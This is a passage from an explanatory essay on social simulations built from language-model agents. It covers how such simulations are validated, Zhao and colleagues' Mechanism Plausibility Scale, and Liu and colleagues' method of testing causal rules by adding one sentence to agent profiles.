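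This is much better evidence about individuals than Schelling had for his counters. But people filling in a questionnaire do not influence one another, and agent-based models are meant to show what happens when they do. A slight bias shared by all the agents will not average out across the population, and interaction may magnify it. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of the discussion site Reddit in which early likes and dislikes influenced later reactions more strongly among the agents than among people.

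### How researchers check the group's behaviour

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that tried to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. Subjective assessment was the main form of validation in 22 of them and the only form in 15. Zhao and colleagues describe the 22 as relying mainly on "believability", but the review's category is broader. It includes judgements by people or other language models about whether the output seemed realistic, as well as loose comparisons with well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers. These comparisons are especially vulnerable to the problem of training text, because that text probably includes any well-known pattern.

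About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models. Only one person classified the studies, and the proportions may have changed since the search in March 2025.

Believability is a weak test even when researchers apply it carefully. Larooij and Törnberg point out that asking one language model to judge another is circular. Untrained people are also unreliable judges, because they struggle to tell generated text from human writing even when statistical comparisons find clear differences. And checking whether the writing is realistic doesn't test whether a model correctly shows how a social media feed affects what people share.

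Most of the studies also relied on a single run, although language models can give different answers to the same question. One reason is cost. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, with short messages. At OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, one run would cost $5. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, with ten repetitions each, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000. A more capable model would raise the cost to $100 a run, or $100,000 in total. The review gives the total as half a million, which does not follow from its own figures. Galan and Izquierdo's thousand runs of up to a million generations would be far too expensive.

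Larooij and Törnberg think simulations whose agents are language models risk losing the advantages of both simple and realistic simulations. If the language models are uncalibrated, the simulation is too complex to understand, unlike Schelling's, and is not backed by data. They suggest that such a simulation may still help researchers try out ideas quickly.

Zhao and colleagues describe researchers who spent a year designing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted the forecasts, but noticing mistakes in the simulations reminded them of practical concerns such as wheelchair ramps.

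### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale for deciding what a simulation can contribute to an explanation, and illustrate its levels with an imaginary simulation of a social media platform. Each level adds something that critics can examine.

At level 0, researchers simulate language-model agents that post, reply and share, and watch what happens. They have not said what they want to explain, so there is no mechanism to assess.

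Level 1 adds a target pattern, defined precisely enough that others can check whether it occurred. The researchers define polarisation as a certain clustering over time in the sentiment scores of the agents' posts, and adjust the simulation until it appears. The simulation now has generative sufficiency and might help forecast polarisation on similar platforms. But the cause could be the agents' instructions, the network of contacts, the program that recommends posts, or some combination of these. An instruction that forces the pattern is acceptable at this level, because the researchers claim only that the simulation can produce it.

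At level 2, the researchers state their intent, which includes a hypothesis and a mapping from parts of the program to parts of the world. Their hypothesis is that users respond to posts they already agree with, and that the platform then amplifies those posts because they attract responses. The agents stand for users, and the simulated feed stands for the real one. Kaplan and Craver's model-to-mechanism requirement calls for this kind of correspondence, which makes it meaningful to ask what would happen without the recommendation program. With language-model agents, the mapping also assumes that the training text contains the right information about how such users behave.

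At level 3, the researchers add evidence to the model. They take the agents' starting opinions from a regional survey and copy a real platform's documented ranking method. They then weaken the amplification and find less polarisation, as earlier empirical studies did. More and better evidence can take a model further within this level, towards an unreachable endpoint called Ω, where researchers would know that the simulation contained every mechanism responsible for the target.

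The scale is more useful as a list of questions than as a grade. Zhao and colleagues put Schelling's model at level 2 and Artificial Anasazi at level 3 because it uses data on climate, harvests and households. But Janssen found that Artificial Anasazi's household rules did little to improve its match with history. A model can therefore reach level 3 even if the evidence gives little support to part of its explanation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that adding some evidence is easy and that the scale does not specify how much is enough.

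Two reviewers also found the scale hard to apply consistently to 15 studies. Their agreement was 0.207, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team revised the guidelines, the reviewers rated individual agents and group patterns separately, and their agreement was 0.503 for the agents but only 0.255 for the groups. The team then turned the scale into a checklist.

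Many of the disagreements arose because the studies used evidence about individual agents to support claims about groups. In a traditional agent-based model, an agent that does not follow its rule is a bug, and researchers do not report a working agent as a finding. Language-model agents are new, so researchers put much effort into showing that the agents remember events or act in character. Zhao and colleagues argue that such evidence does not support an explanation of the group's behaviour.

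Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simulation of how fake news spreads, in which the agents shared news in ways that fitted their personalities and friendships. They object that the researchers treated this as support for an account of how news spreads through a population. Such spread also depends on who is connected to whom and what each person sees. The objection seems right, because evidence that the agents are realistic supports only one part of the explanation, and the researchers still have to test how the parts combine.

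### Adding one sentence at a time

Liu and colleagues developed a method for testing such explanations inside a simulation. They run the simulation with and without one added sentence in every agent's profile, keeping the language model, the rest of the profiles and the starting conditions the same. Before testing a sentence, they write down which way they expect it to change the result. They repeat the comparison with different models and phrasings, then read the agents' records to see whether the proposed process took place.

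They tested 23 such rules in four simulated worlds. Twelve had an effect in the predicted direction, meaning that the whole of the 90% interval around the estimated effect lay on that side of zero. One rule from each world shows why the records matter:

| World | Added rule | Effect on the result | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | The family dislikes being outnumbered | The gap between white and Black departure rates rose from 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points | Both groups left more often, especially white households |
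| Shared fund with punishment | The player will pay to make a point | The share of decisions to contribute fell by 2.7 percentage points | There were 15.6 more punishments per run |
| Group discussion | The participant prefers to speak frankly | No clear change in how extreme opinions were | Agents spoke about two and a half times as often |
| Shared funds with changing groups | The player tends to copy others | The average contribution rose by 1.76 credits | Contributions were already higher before players had seen anyone else's |

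The last result does not show that generosity spreads from person to person, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that it does. The players gave more after the researchers told them that they tended to copy others, but copying cannot explain why they already gave more in the first round, when there was nobody to copy. Liu and colleagues say that generosity might still have spread later, and that testing this would require changing what players can see of one another's contributions.

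The researchers also had to adjust the worlds before testing anything. When households on the street could choose as many actions as they liked, they spent their time on conversation and routine activities and rarely decided to move. Limiting them to one action made moving common enough to study. The limit is reasonable for comparing rules, but it means the number of moves is not a finding about real families.

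In two of the worlds, the agents behaved differently from the people in the experiments that inspired them. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's experiments, people kept contributing to a shared fund when they could punish one another. Without any added rule, the agents contributed in 88.6% of decisions in the first three rounds but only 79.2% in the last three, and 52% of their punishments were given to players who had contributed at least their group's average. In Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni's experiments, discussion made groups more extreme, whereas the agents tended to compromise.

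Both experiments are well known, so these failures suggest that language models do not always repeat published findings. They are also a reason not to treat the agents as substitutes for people. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their agents behave like real people, and recommend using the method to choose and refine explanations before testing them on human data. Used this way, the simulations supply what Alexandrova calls templates for causal hypotheses. For example, a researcher could take the result about frank speech and test whether asking people to speak frankly also makes them talk more without making their opinions more extreme.
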